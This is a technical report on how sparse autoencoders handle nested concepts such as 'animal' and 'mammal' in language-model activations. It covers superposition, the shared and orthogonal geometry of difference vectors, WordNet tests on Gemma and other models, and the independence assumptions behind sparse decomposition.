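# Nested concepts such as "mammal" and "animal" in sparse autoencoders: shared directions and misassigned activation

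## Background: concepts as directions, and how sparse autoencoders look for them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal state of a larger network, usually a language model, into parts that a person can name, such as a part for Arabic script or a part for animals. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) describes sparse autoencoders as the standard tool for this purpose. They have trouble with nested concepts. Every mammal is an animal, and a language model's internal vector for "mammal" contains much of its vector for "animal". An autoencoder often assigns this shared component to the wrong part.

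### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called its activation. A list of d numbers marks a point in a space of d dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a model with one layer of 512 neurons, so each activation was a list of 512 numbers.

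The individual numbers seldom mean much. One neuron in that model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Directions in the space, which are particular mixtures of the numbers, are more likely to be meaningful. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along a direction of length 1. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "furriness" as its example. If an activation extends far along the furriness direction, the model at that layer is representing the input as strongly furry.

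The linear representation hypothesis extends this picture to concepts in general. In the form that Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give it, an activation x is a weighted sum:

x = z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + … + z_M v_M

Each v is the direction for one concept, and each z is how strongly that concept is present. For any given text, nearly all the z are zero. In their example, a headline reports that Djokovic beat Nadal at Wimbledon. The z for tennis, each player, events in England and decisive victories should all be above zero, and the z for algebraic geometry should not.

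The best-known evidence that concepts are directions is arithmetic on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) shows that the wider evidence is mixed. One set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies on one test but fewer than 30% on a larger one. The survey distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the circle in which language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute, and success with one concept in one model is little evidence about other concepts or models. The rest of this report does not depend on the strong version, but it does depend on "animal" and "mammal" being represented linearly, which requires separate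 evidence.

### More concepts than dimensions

A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but a model must distinguish far more concepts than that to write passable English. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) proposed that networks fit in more concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles, which it called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that when one concept is present, several others also appear faintly present. Interference does little harm if concepts are sparse, meaning that each occurs rarely.

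Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on small networks that had to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then recover them. When the concepts occurred often, a network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each concept occurred rarely, the network stored more than two, although they interfered with each other. They said it was very unclear what carries over to real networks.

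Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, calculated how many concepts superposition can fit into a given number of dimensions. Suppose that at most k concepts are present at once, each at strength 1 or less, and that we read a concept by taking the dot product of the activation with that concept's direction. Every other concept present then adds an error no larger than its overlap with that direction. If every overlap is below ε/k, the total error stays below ε. The number of dimensions needed to keep overlaps this small grows roughly with the square of k, but only with the logarithm of the total number of concepts, so a modest increase in dimensions makes room for far more concepts.

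Mencattini and colleagues state the hypothesis formally with three conditions: there are far more directions than dimensions, any two directions are nearly at right angles, and only a few are active at once.

### The sparse autoencoder

Superposition makes an activation hard to interpret because, when there are more directions than dimensions, many mixtures of directions add up to the same vector. The vector alone does not show which mixture is right, so the usual approach is to prefer the one with the fewest directions.

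Peng and colleagues give an intuition for why this preference should favour real concepts. In their example, someone with a tight word limit sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and saves a word each time by saying "sidewalktree". But when this person sees a tree with no sidewalk, they need "sidewalktree" plus a second word for the missing sidewalk. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would have worked better. The argument depends on trees and sidewalks each appearing without the other.

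A sparse autoencoder turns the preference into a training procedure. It has two halves, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write in what is now the usual form. The encoder converts the activation x into a much longer list f:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

W_enc is a table with one row for each unit of the autoencoder. To get a unit's value, take the dot product of x with the unit's row, add the unit's constant from b_enc, and replace the result with zero if it is negative. ReLU is the name of that last operation. The decoder then rebuilds an approximation of the original activation:

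x_hat = W_dec f + b_dec

W_dec has one column for each unit. The decoder multiplies each column by its unit's value, sums the results and adds the constant vector b_dec. Bricken and colleagues used this method to expand 512 neurons into as many as 131,072 units, and trained on 8 billion activations.

Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find. Training only adjusts the two tables and the constants to lower a loss:

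loss = ‖x − x_hat‖² + λ S(f)

The squared distance between x and x_hat is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a penalty that grows as more units become active, and λ sets its weight. With a fixed number of units, a sparser description generally reconstructs x less accurately.

There are two common measures of sparsity: L0, the number of units with a value above zero, and L1, the sum of their values. L0 is the quantity of interest, but a count moves in jumps and gives training no slope to follow. The types of autoencoder differ mainly in how they deal with this:

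- An L1 autoencoder uses the sum of the values as its penalty, in place of the count.
- A TopK autoencoder has no penalty and simply keeps the k largest values for each activation, setting the rest to zero.
- A JumpReLU autoencoder gives each unit a threshold of its own, sets any value below the threshold to zero, and penalises L0 directly, with an approximation that supplies the missing slope.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the values of units that should be active. Training could lower the penalty by making the values in f tiny and the decoder columns long to compensate, so every column is usually held at length 1. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) treats JumpReLU and BatchTopK as state of the art. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that applies its limit on active units across a whole batch of activations, so some activations get more than k units and others fewer.

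### Features, latents and their two directions

Bricken and colleagues used "feature" for both the units of their autoencoder and the concepts they hoped those units would match. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) use separate terms for the two. A feature is a concept that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it. A latent is one unit of a sparse autoencoder, which may or may not match a feature. A latent fires on an input when its value in f is above zero.

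Each latent has two vectors. Its encoder direction, a row of W_enc, determines when and how strongly the latent fires. Its decoder direction, a column of W_dec, is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

The direction that best detects a concept can differ from the vector the model adds for it, as Garg and colleagues show using the concepts "cat" and "happy". With invented numbers, suppose that the model adds (1, 0) to an activation for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". The angle between these vectors is well below 90 degrees, so reading off "cat" with (1, 0) gives a dot product of 0.6 on a happy text with no cat in it, when it should give zero. Reading it off with (1, −0.75) gives exactly 1 for "cat" and exactly 0 for "happy". A good detector for a concept has to be at right angles to the vectors of the other concepts, which can tilt it away from the concept's own vector.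 A latent for "cat" would therefore do best with (1, −0.75) as its encoder direction and (1, 0) as its decoder direction.

### How latents get their names

Training does not label the latents. To label one, people search a large body of text for the passages on which it fires most strongly and identify what those passages have in common. Often a language model reads the passages. In *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), GPT-4o-mini wrote a description from passages with the firing token marked. A model then used that description to predict which of a set of fresh passages made the latent fire. The strongest examples can be unrepresentative, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a procedure that uses the top ten examples plus five more from each quarter of the latent's range of firing strengths, including weak firing.

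Some labels are wrong, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) puts latents with incorrect automatic descriptions in their own category. Even when a label fits the passages on which a latent fires, those passages don't show where it should have fired but didn't. Bricken and colleagues checked both where a latent for Arabic script fired and where it failed to fire. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the tokens in their data, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The label accurately described what activated the latent, but the latent did not cover all Arabic script. It did not fire on five examples of the prefix "al-" (Arabic for "the"), where a different Arabic latent fired instead.

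Researchers use linear probes and ablation to check a label against evidence other than more passages. A linear probe is a simple classifier. To build one, researchers label texts by whether they contain a concept, then fit a single direction that separates the two groups of activations. A probe's accuracy can depend on how the concept is framed. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on moves in the board game Othello, where probes for white against black stones were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. Probes also serve as a baseline for sparse autoencoders, and *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) points to growing evidence that autoencoders often do worse than plain linear methods.

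A probe can show that an activation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Researchers test for use with ablation, in which they set a latent to zero, run the rest of the model as before and compare the output. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic latent, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters.

### "Animal" and "mammal"

Two concepts are nested when one implies the other. Chanin and colleagues describe this in terms of firing. Whenever the child concept (here "mammal") is present, the parent ("animal") must be present too, though the parent may occur alone.

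As a working example, let a be the unit direction for "animal", and let m be a unit direction at right angles to it for what "mammal" adds. A trout, which is an animal but not a mammal, gives the activation a, a dog gives a + m, and a brick gives zero. Every concept is either absent or present at strength 1, so an activation is the sum of the vectors of its concepts. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) also formalises the hypothesis this way. How closely the vectors in real models follow this pattern has to be measured.

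In the invented data, 5% of inputs are mammals, 20% are other animals and 75% are not animals. "Animal" is therefore present on 25% of inputs and "mammal" on 5%, the same rates that Chanin and colleagues used for the parent and child concepts in a toy experiment.

An autoencoder with one latent for each of these concepts would have an "animal" latent with a as both its encoder and decoder direction, and a "mammal" latent with m as both. On "dog", the dot products are a · (a + m) = 1 and m · (a + m) = 1, so both latents fire at strength 1 and the reconstruction is a + m, with no error. Across the data set, two latents are active on 5% of inputs and one is active on 20%, an average of 0.3 active latents per input.

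Other autoencoders reconstruct the same data just as exactly. In one, the "mammal" latent adds m + 0.5a, and the "animal" latent fires at half strength on mammals to supply the remaining 0.5a. This is a mild case of what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. Both latents still fire on "dog", and someone reading the passages that activate them most could well give them the same labels as before. If a latent labeled "animal" and another labeled "mammal" both fire on "dog", does that show that the model holds two separate concepts there?

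## What it means for "animal" and "mammal" to share a direction

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, call the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" "strongly co-linear" and expect sparse autoencoders to have trouble separating them. Strictly, colinear vectors lie on one line and differ only in magnitude, whereas the vectors for nested concepts share a component but also differ in direction. This distinction matters when two latents fire on "dog".

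### A shared line and a shared component

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Suppose a model represented "animal" as a vector a and "mammal" as 2a. A trout would give a, a dog would give 2a, and the cosine between the two concepts would be 1. A latent could still pick out dogs by firing only above 1.5a, but it would also fire on a passage about fish emphatic enough to reach 2a. Magnitude would have to represent both how strongly an animal is present and what kind of animal it is.

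In the working example, "mammal" does not lie on the line of a. Its concept vector is a + m, which has length √2, so

cos(a, a + m) = a · (a + m) / (1 × √2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71

The animal direction a has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept vector for "mammal", which is an angle of 45 degrees, but it is at right angles to the difference vector m, with cos(a, m) = 0. Two researchers could therefore report different angles between "animal" and "mammal" in the same model and both be right, because one used the concept vector and the other used the difference vector.

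The value 0.71 depends on m being as long as a. If m were t times as long as a, the cosine would be 1/√(1 + t²), which is 0.89 for t = 0.5 and 0.32 for t = 3. The vectors approach strict colinearity as t approaches zero. A high cosine does not show that one concept implies the other. Let b be a unit direction for what "bird" adds, at right angles to both a and m. If a and m also have unit length, the concept vectors a + m and a + b have a cosine of 0.5, although no mammal is a bird.

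The choice of vector affects detection too. These are the dot products of the example's activations with each candidate vector:

| Activation | with a | with m | with a + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog (a + m) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| trout (a) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| brick (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only m separates mammals from other animals without a threshold. A latent whose encoder direction was the whole concept vector a + m would also fire on the trout, half as strongly as on a mammal, unless a threshold cut off the lower value.

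### One activation, two descriptions

At least two descriptions fit the activation for "dog" exactly. In the first, the model adds two vectors, a for "animal" and m for "mammal", each at strength 1. In the second, it adds one vector, c = a + m, which stands for "mammal" as a whole.

What does not work is to add both concept vectors:

a + (a + m) = 2a + m

This counts "animal" twice and misses the true activation by a whole a. If an autoencoder has one latent with decoder direction a and another whose decoder supplies a + m, the two can't both fire at full strength on "dog" without spoiling the reconstruction. Either the "animal" latent stays at zero on dogs, or the "mammal" latent contributes only the difference vector. (Which of these an autoencoder ought to find is a separate question.)

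To work out what each latent contributes, we need to know whether real models represent "mammal" as a + m, and whether m is orthogonal to a.

### Why the difference vector should be at right angles to the parent

Park and colleagues derive the right angle from what a concept vector is meant to do. They work at the end of the model, where it chooses the next token. The model has a vector λ for the text so far and a fixed vector γ, called the unembedding vector, for each token in its vocabulary. A token's score is the dot product of λ and γ, and the model converts scores into probabilities so that the log-odds between two tokens equal the difference between their scores. Adding a vector v to λ therefore changes the log-odds of "dog" against "trout" by v · (γ_dog − γ_trout).

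A concept in this setting is a set of tokens. The set for "mammal" contains "dog", "cats" and "Tiger", and lies wholly inside the set for "animal". A vector represents "animal" if adding it to λ makes animal tokens more likely without affecting either concepts that can vary freely alongside "animal" or the odds between concepts inside "animal", such as mammal against bird. The language of a text and the sex of the person it mentions are an example of two concepts that can vary freely alongside each other. Park and colleagues argue that a vector that favoured mammals over birds would be a blend of "animal" and "mammal".

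These conditions fix a direction but not a length, and without lengths we can't subtract one concept from another. In the working example, (a + m) − a is m, but (a + m) − 5a is m − 4a, which is far from perpendicular to a. The length comes from the condition that adding the "animal" vector must not disturb concepts inside "animal". For example, it must not change the odds of "dog" against "trout", so the two tokens must have the same dot product with the vector. By the same reasoning, all the non-animal tokens share one value, which must be lower. Park and colleagues move the origin so that the lower value is zero, then set the vector's length to the gap between the two values, measured along the vector's direction.

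They also have to decide what counts as a right angle. Any invertible change of coordinates for the token vectors, with a matching change for λ, leaves every score as it was. Angles in the raw coordinates therefore need not mean anything for the model's output. Park and colleagues choose coordinates in which freely varying concepts are at right angles, and call the dot product in those coordinates the causal inner product. They estimate the coordinates by whitening the token vectors:

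g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

This subtracts the average token vector and then rescales the space until the vocabulary varies equally in every direction.

With ℓ for a concept vector, the argument has five steps:

1. Vectors that meet the conditions exist for both "animal" and "mammal".
2. The difference ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal then has one dot product with every mammal token, a lower one with every other animal token, and zero with the rest of the vocabulary.
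3. Adding this difference to λ shifts probability from other animals to mammals. It does not change the odds among mammals, among other animals, or among tokens for things that aren't animals. The difference is therefore the vector of a concept in its own right, that of being a mammal rather than some other animal.
4. This concept lies inside "animal", so adding ℓ_animal must leave it alone.
5. Under the causal inner product, a vector that leaves a concept alone is at right angles to that concept's vector. Hence ℓ_animal is at right angles to ℓ_mammal − ℓ_animal.

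In the notation of the working example, the conclusion is a · m = 0. By similar reasoning, the difference between two siblings, such as "bird" and "mammal", is at right angles to their parent. Successive steps down a hierarchy are also at right angles to each other, so what "animal" adds to "organism" is at right angles to what "mammal" adds to "animal".

The result depends heavily on the definition, which requires that the "animal" vector not change the odds between mammals and birds. A model might contain no vector that meets this requirement. Park and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce exact concept vectors, and expect the dot products of animal tokens to scatter around a common value. The result also depends on the whitened coordinates. When they centred Gemma's token vectors but did not whiten them, the cosines between parents and difference vectors were no longer close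 to zero.

The theorem also places "trout" differently from the working example. In the theorem, a "mammal" vector of a + m must have a dot product of zero with every token that is not a mammal. If "trout" were at a, the product would be 1, so it has to be at a − m, where (a + m) · (a − m) = 0. This gives a trout a component pointing away from "mammal", whereas in the working example a trout is at a. In both versions, a and m are at right angles and a dog is at a + m.

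### The tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B, a model with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions. They took their hierarchy from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested categories. They kept every category with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector with a form of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the category's members score close to one another and far from other words.

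They first checked whether such vectors exist by estimating each one from 70% of a category's words and projecting the remaining 30% onto it. They scaled the projection so that a perfect member would score 1 and an unrelated word 0. Held-out members scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, held-out members scored close to 0, so a category of arbitrary words has no such vector.

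Next they added the vector from "plant" to "animal" to the context vector. The log-odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log-odds of reptile words against mammal words changed by only −0.06. On average, then, the effect was as selective as the definition requires. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22 across word pairs, so the log-odds for a given pair of a mammal and a reptile often rose or fell by about one unit. The test is also less independent of the geometry than the word "intervention" suggests, because the change in log-odds at the last layer is the dot product of the added vector and a difference of two token vectors. This is the same for every context, so no text has to pass through the model.

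To test for the right angle, they computed the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between the child's vector and the parent's. The cosine was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, and results were largely the same for verbs and for a second model, LLaMA-3-8B.

### How much of the right angle comes free

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that random data give similar results. They reran the original code on three kinds of material that should not show the pattern:

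- A dictionary of emotion words. Words for joy looked unrelated to the vector for sadness, where Golechha and colleagues expected them to point the opposite way.
- Five nonsense categories, each with around a hundred random objects as its members. They showed the same right angles as the animals, and the same arrangement of sibling categories as the corners of a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions).
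- Random vectors in place of Gemma's trained token vectors. The right angles and the simplices appeared again.

The emotion words are weak evidence against the theory. The theory requires any word outside a category to have a dot product of zero with the category's vector, and "joy" is not a kind of sadness. The example does show that these coordinates treat opposites the same way as unrelated words, which Golechha and colleagues consider a poor property for studying or steering a model.

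The nonsense categories and the random vectors are harder to dismiss, and a small calculation shows why they behave as they do. Take any two words, say "dog" and "brick", whose vectors p and q have length 1 and are at right angles. Declare a category with these two as its only members, and let the category's vector be their average, s = (p + q)/2. What "dog" adds to the category is p − s = (p − q)/2, and

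s · (p − s) = (|p|² − |q|²)/4 = 0

In the working example, the difference vector is at right angles to the parent, and the cosine between child and parent is 0.71. These numbers came from averaging two unrelated words.

Golechha and colleagues make the point with six tokens in six dimensions, which whitening can place exactly at right angles. They call three of the tokens "bleggs" and three "rubes", give each blegg its own kind, and say that the theorem's right angles hold for this invented hierarchy. The printed example mistakenly uses the sum of the three token vectors as the vector for "blegg", and the inner product of that sum with a difference vector is −2. Using the average instead, as the original rule for lengths requires, makes the inner product zero, and the example works.

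Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't put all the token vectors at exact right angles. But random directions in n dimensions typically have cosines of magnitude around 1/√n, which is 0.02 for 2,048 dimensions, so they are nearly at right angles anyway. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the right angles are a trivial consequence of whitening and high dimensionality.

Park and colleagues' 2025 version of the theory includes controls that answer part of this. In one, they replaced each parent with a randomly chosen category, and the cosine moved far from zero. This check is useful because it shows that random directions, which tend to be at right angles, do not produce a zero on this test. If a child c and an arbitrary category r are unit vectors at right angles, then (c − r) · r is −1, and the cosine between c − r and r is −0.71. The cosine is zero only when the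 child's projection onto the parent equals the parent. Unrelated words can meet this condition when the parent's average includes the child's own words, as in the calculation with "dog" and "brick".

Park and colleagues acknowledge this, and show with random vectors that including one set of words in another is enough to produce the 90-degree angle. Their shuffled vectors also had it when they estimated each category from all of its words. They then sampled 70% of the words separately for each category, so that the sample for "animal" no longer contained the whole sample for "mammal". The cosines stayed close to zero for the real vectors but not for the shuffled ones.

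For words that have nothing in common, separate 70% samples give an expected cosine of about −0.24 if the child has half of its parent's words. Park and colleagues call a cosine of −0.2 "highly nontrivial" in a space with this many dimensions. The cosine doesn't drop this way for real words because the animals missing from one sample resemble those in the other. The split test is therefore good evidence that animal words share a component that does not depend on which animals go into the estimate. It is weaker evidence for the right angle as a separate fact, because the right angle mostly follows from treating a parent as roughly the average of its members.

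### Measurements in the middle layers

All these tests use the fixed token vectors at the model's output. Sparse autoencoders usually work on activations from earlier layers, where Park and colleagues have no method for finding the right coordinates. Two studies from 2026 examine activations from those layers.

Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, measured 44 pretrained models, 25 for images and 19 for language, the latter from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. They recorded activations after every layer, averaged them over tokens in the language models, and whitened them. They represented each concept by the centroid (the average) of its members, and took the family relations between concepts from WordNet. Three averages describe the result:

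- The cosine between a child and its parent was about 0.72.
- The cosine between the child's difference vector and the parent was about 0.
- The cosine between the difference vectors of two siblings was about −0.30.

The pattern held at every layer. If we take the averages at face value, a cosine of 0.72 and a right angle make the difference vector 0.96 times as long as the parent's vector, so the working example, with its cosine of 0.71, is close to a typical case. The example leaves out siblings. In the measured models, the direction that "bird" adds to "animal" points partly away from the one that "mammal" adds, so the third cosine is not 0, as it would be under the simplest assumption, that the two are at right angles.

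If the centroid for "mammal" averages over the same dogs and cats as its children's centroids, two of the three numbers follow from arithmetic alone. The children's differences from their average sum to zero, so their average dot product with the parent is zero whatever the concepts are. If k children are evenly spaced around their average, the cosine between any two of their difference vectors is −1/(k − 1), which is −0.33 for four children. The parent-child cosine is more informative. Four children with nothing in common would each have a cosine of 0.5 with their average, so 0.72 suggests a real shared component, unless most families in the data are very small.

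Shang and colleagues report further evidence, which averaging can't explain. They rotated the activations of one model to match those of another, without stretching them, and compared differences between concepts, such as the vector from "cat" to "dog", in the two models. The average cosine between these differences was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of image models, and 0.49 between an image model and a language model. In a version of the comparison that used individual inputs, untrained networks scored near zero. Separately trained models therefore distinguish concepts in similar directions.

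Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, asked whether a linear rule can lead from a child concept to its parent. They studied two Llama models and two Qwen3 models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on hierarchies of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. Many of the names were several tokens long, which the method based on token vectors can't handle. For each subject area and level of the hierarchy, they used a single linear map to approximate how the model computes a parent's activation from a child's, for example "Japan" from "Osaka". Running the map backwards gave them a direction for each parent in the space of the children's activations, and they assigned each child to the parent whose direction had the largest dot product with the child's activation. They tested on branches held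 out of training, for example Asia and Africa after training on the other continents, and used only relations that the model could already identify in a quiz.

In Llama 3.1 8B, this method picked the right parent for 72% of organisms, 68% of places and 93% of organisations, but only 52% of research topics. A linear classifier did worse in every area, even though its training data included some of the test data. The method could make errors at any level. For example, it correctly placed "dolphin" under cetaceans but then placed cetaceans under fish.

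Sakata and colleagues also edited activations. In a prompt such as "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France from the activation for "Paris", added the one for Germany, and checked whether "Germany" became the more likely completion. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits worked in 67% of cases for places and 57% for organisms. On the examples shared by all four models, the success rate for organisms ranged from 12% in Qwen3 14B to 65% in Llama 3.2 3B. The directions in Qwen3 14B identified the right parent 80% of the time, so a direction can evidently identify a concept well and still be ineffective for changing it.

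The maps needed only about 150 to 250 dimensions out of several thousand. Each subject area had its own subspace, but the hierarchy had a similar shape in all of them.

These results show that the middle layers encode information about a concept's parent linearly and that this information affects predictions, but they don't show that a child's vector contains its parent's. A linear map can turn one direction into any other, so it could map "dog" to "mammal" even if the two vectors had no component in common. The cosines from Shang and colleagues are more direct evidence of a shared component in the middle layers.

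### Word statistics as a rival explanation

The theory of Park and colleagues starts from what a concept vector should do when someone adds it to an activation. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive nearly the same geometry from how often words appear near one another in text, without reference to function.

They assume that this depends on how far apart two words are in the WordNet hierarchy, counted in steps along its branches. "Tree" is one step from "plant" and two from "organism", and it does appear more often near "plant". For each pair of words they compare the frequency with which the two occur together, P_ij, with the frequency expected if the words were independent, P_i P_j:

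M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

In real text, the average of M decays roughly exponentially with distance d, as α e^(−βd). The theory treats individual pairs' deviations from this average as noise.

The link to geometry is word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on the words around it. Earlier work showed that these vectors come from the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector is a pattern of values across the words that M rescales without changing its shape. Its eigenvalue, the scaling factor, determines how widely the word vectors spread along that pattern.

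Four words are enough to see what follows. Let M be 1 for a word with itself, 0.5 for the siblings "bird" and "fish" and for "flower" and "tree", and 0.2 for a plant with an animal (invented numbers). There are four eigenvectors:

- The same value for all four words, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.9.
- Plus for the animals and minus for the plants, with eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1.
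- Plus for "bird", minus for "fish" and zero for the plants, with eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.
- Plus for "flower", minus for "tree" and zero for the animals, also with eigenvalue 0.5.

The division between plants and animals takes up more of the space than the division between birds and fish because closely related concepts occur together more often than distant ones. Nava and Wyart prove this for complete trees of any depth in which every branching is alike. Swapping the two branches below any node leaves all distances in the tree unchanged, so each eigenvector can be chosen either to depend on level alone or to contrast the branches below a single node. If the entries of M are positive and fall with distance, the leading contrasts are ordered from coarse to fine.

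They tested the prediction on word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's token vectors by sampling thousands of small trees from WordNet, each with three levels of branching. In both sets, the leading eigenvectors matched the predicted ones much better than they did when words were randomly reassigned to vectors. The pattern in Gemma appeared with and without whitening, which makes it hard to attribute to whitening.

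Nava and Wyart then repeated the right-angle test on Gemma's concept vectors and on artificial vectors built only from the fitted exponential curve. As in the stricter WordNet control, they estimated the concept vectors from separate 70% samples. In both cases, the difference vectors were nearly at right angles to their parents, and the cosines moved well away from zero when the parents were shuffled. Even in the artificial vectors, which contain no noise, the angle was not exactly 90 degrees. The pattern that Park and colleagues predicted from function therefore also appears in vectors that have no function and contain only distances in a tree.

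A random assignment of vectors to words matches the predicted eigenvectors less well than the true assignment does, which is also evidence that the geometry does not come only from high dimensionality and averaging. The shared component reflects the contexts in which the words appear, but it need not come from a mechanism for reasoning about kinds of things.

Nava and Wyart write that such organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it." A model may still use a structure that arose for other reasons. For example, it could learn a shared "animal" component from word statistics and then rely on it to determine whether something breathes. The edits by Sakata and colleagues show that some information about parent concepts affects predictions, but they swap one parent for another and do not remove a component that parent and child share. The claim that function does not drive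 the organisation goes further than the proofs, which cover word2vec and idealised trees. It is still unknown how transformers, the networks behind current language models, develop similar vectors during training. The theory also leaves out ambiguous words, which a language model has to interpret from context.

One could test directly how the model uses a and m by removing a from the activation for "dog" and leaving m in place. If the model then stopped predicting what is true of all animals but still predicted what is specific to mammals, it would be using the two parts separately. If both kinds of prediction failed, treating "mammal" as a single vector would describe the model's behaviour better, even if a and m were orthogonal.

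## The independence assumptions in sparse decomposition, and how nesting breaks them

A common explanation for the trouble with nested concepts is that sparse autoencoders assume independence. The phrase covers four different claims, which come from different places and fare differently when one concept implies another:

| Claim | Where it comes from | Does nesting violate it? |
|---|---|---|
| The directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles | The linear representation hypothesis | Yes for the concept vectors a and a + m, no for a and the difference vector m |
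| Concepts occur independently of one another | The usual justification for sparse autoencoders | Yes |
| The sparsity penalty is a sum over latents, which implies a belief that latents fire independently | The training loss | Yes, the implied belief is false |
| Each token or image patch is independent of its neighbours | The training loss | No |

### Directions at right angles

Following *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), Mencattini and colleagues place three conditions on the linear representation hypothesis. One is near-orthogonality, which requires the dot product of any two unit-length concept directions to stay below a small number ε.

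Peng and colleagues assume a weaker condition, that small groups of directions do not nearly cancel out. If a list v has few nonzero entries, the sum of the directions weighted by those entries must be at least γ times as long as v, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. The unit vectors along a and a + m have a cosine of 0.71, which is far too high for any small ε. They cancel most when one is subtracted from the other, and the result is √(1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.54 times as long as v. The pair therefore meets the weaker condition at γ = 0.5.

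*From Flat to Hierarchical* overstates the constraint when it describes standard autoencoders as enforcing near-orthogonality everywhere. The training loss has no term for the angles between decoder directions, and an encoder direction can tilt away from its decoder direction to avoid interference, as in the example of "cat" and "happy". But, as the paper points out, the encoder has to detect each concept with a single linear projection. With far more concepts than dimensions, an encoder direction can't be at right angles to every other concept, so large overlaps still do harm.

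Whether nesting violates the condition depends on the choice of vectors. *From Flat to Hierarchical* assigns each concept to a level of the hierarchy and requires right angles only between levels, which it calls conditional orthogonality. This requirement corresponds to using difference vectors, and a and m satisfy it exactly. It permits overlaps between siblings such as "mammal" and "bird", which the original hypothesis rules out. Shang and colleagues measured an average cosine of −0.30 between the difference vectors of siblings, which is hard to call nearly orthogonal.

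### Concepts that occur together

The three conditions describe a single activation and don't specify how often concepts occur together. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that the conditions still imply independence, because if we can manipulate each direction separately, the data must consist of concepts that vary separately. This does not follow, since a researcher can add m to the activation for a brick even though no text describes a mammal that isn't an animal.

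Nested concepts are far from independent. In the working example, "animal" is present on 25% of inputs and "mammal" on 5%. If the two were independent, both would be present on 1.25% of inputs (0.25 × 0.05). Both are actually present on 5%, because every mammal is an animal.

| Input | Probability if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| animal and mammal | 0.0125 | 0.05 |
| animal, not mammal | 0.2375 | 0.20 |
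| mammal, not animal | 0.0375 | 0 |
| neither | 0.7125 | 0.75 |

"Animal" and "mammal" occur together four times as often as they would by chance. For any nested pair, this ratio is 1 divided by the parent's probability, so it would be 100 for a parent present on 1% of inputs. However, the correlation coefficient between the two is only 0.40, so a search for strongly correlated concepts could miss them. The clearest sign of nesting is the zero in the third row.

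The independence assumption comes mainly from the theory of superposition, which is used to justify sparse autoencoders. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that researchers have mostly studied superposition with sparse, uncorrelated features.

Elhage and colleagues did test correlated features. They trained a network to store two sets of ten correlated features in ten dimensions. The network put the features within each set nearly at right angles, so most of the overlap was between sets. When they gave a network only two dimensions for three correlated pairs, it placed the members of a pair side by side, and sometimes the correlated features collapsed together.

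Prieto and colleagues used more realistic correlations. They recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia text, excluding function words, appeared in each passage. They then trained a network to compress and reconstruct these records. With 200 dimensions, the words' directions clustered by meaning. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when training included weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small.

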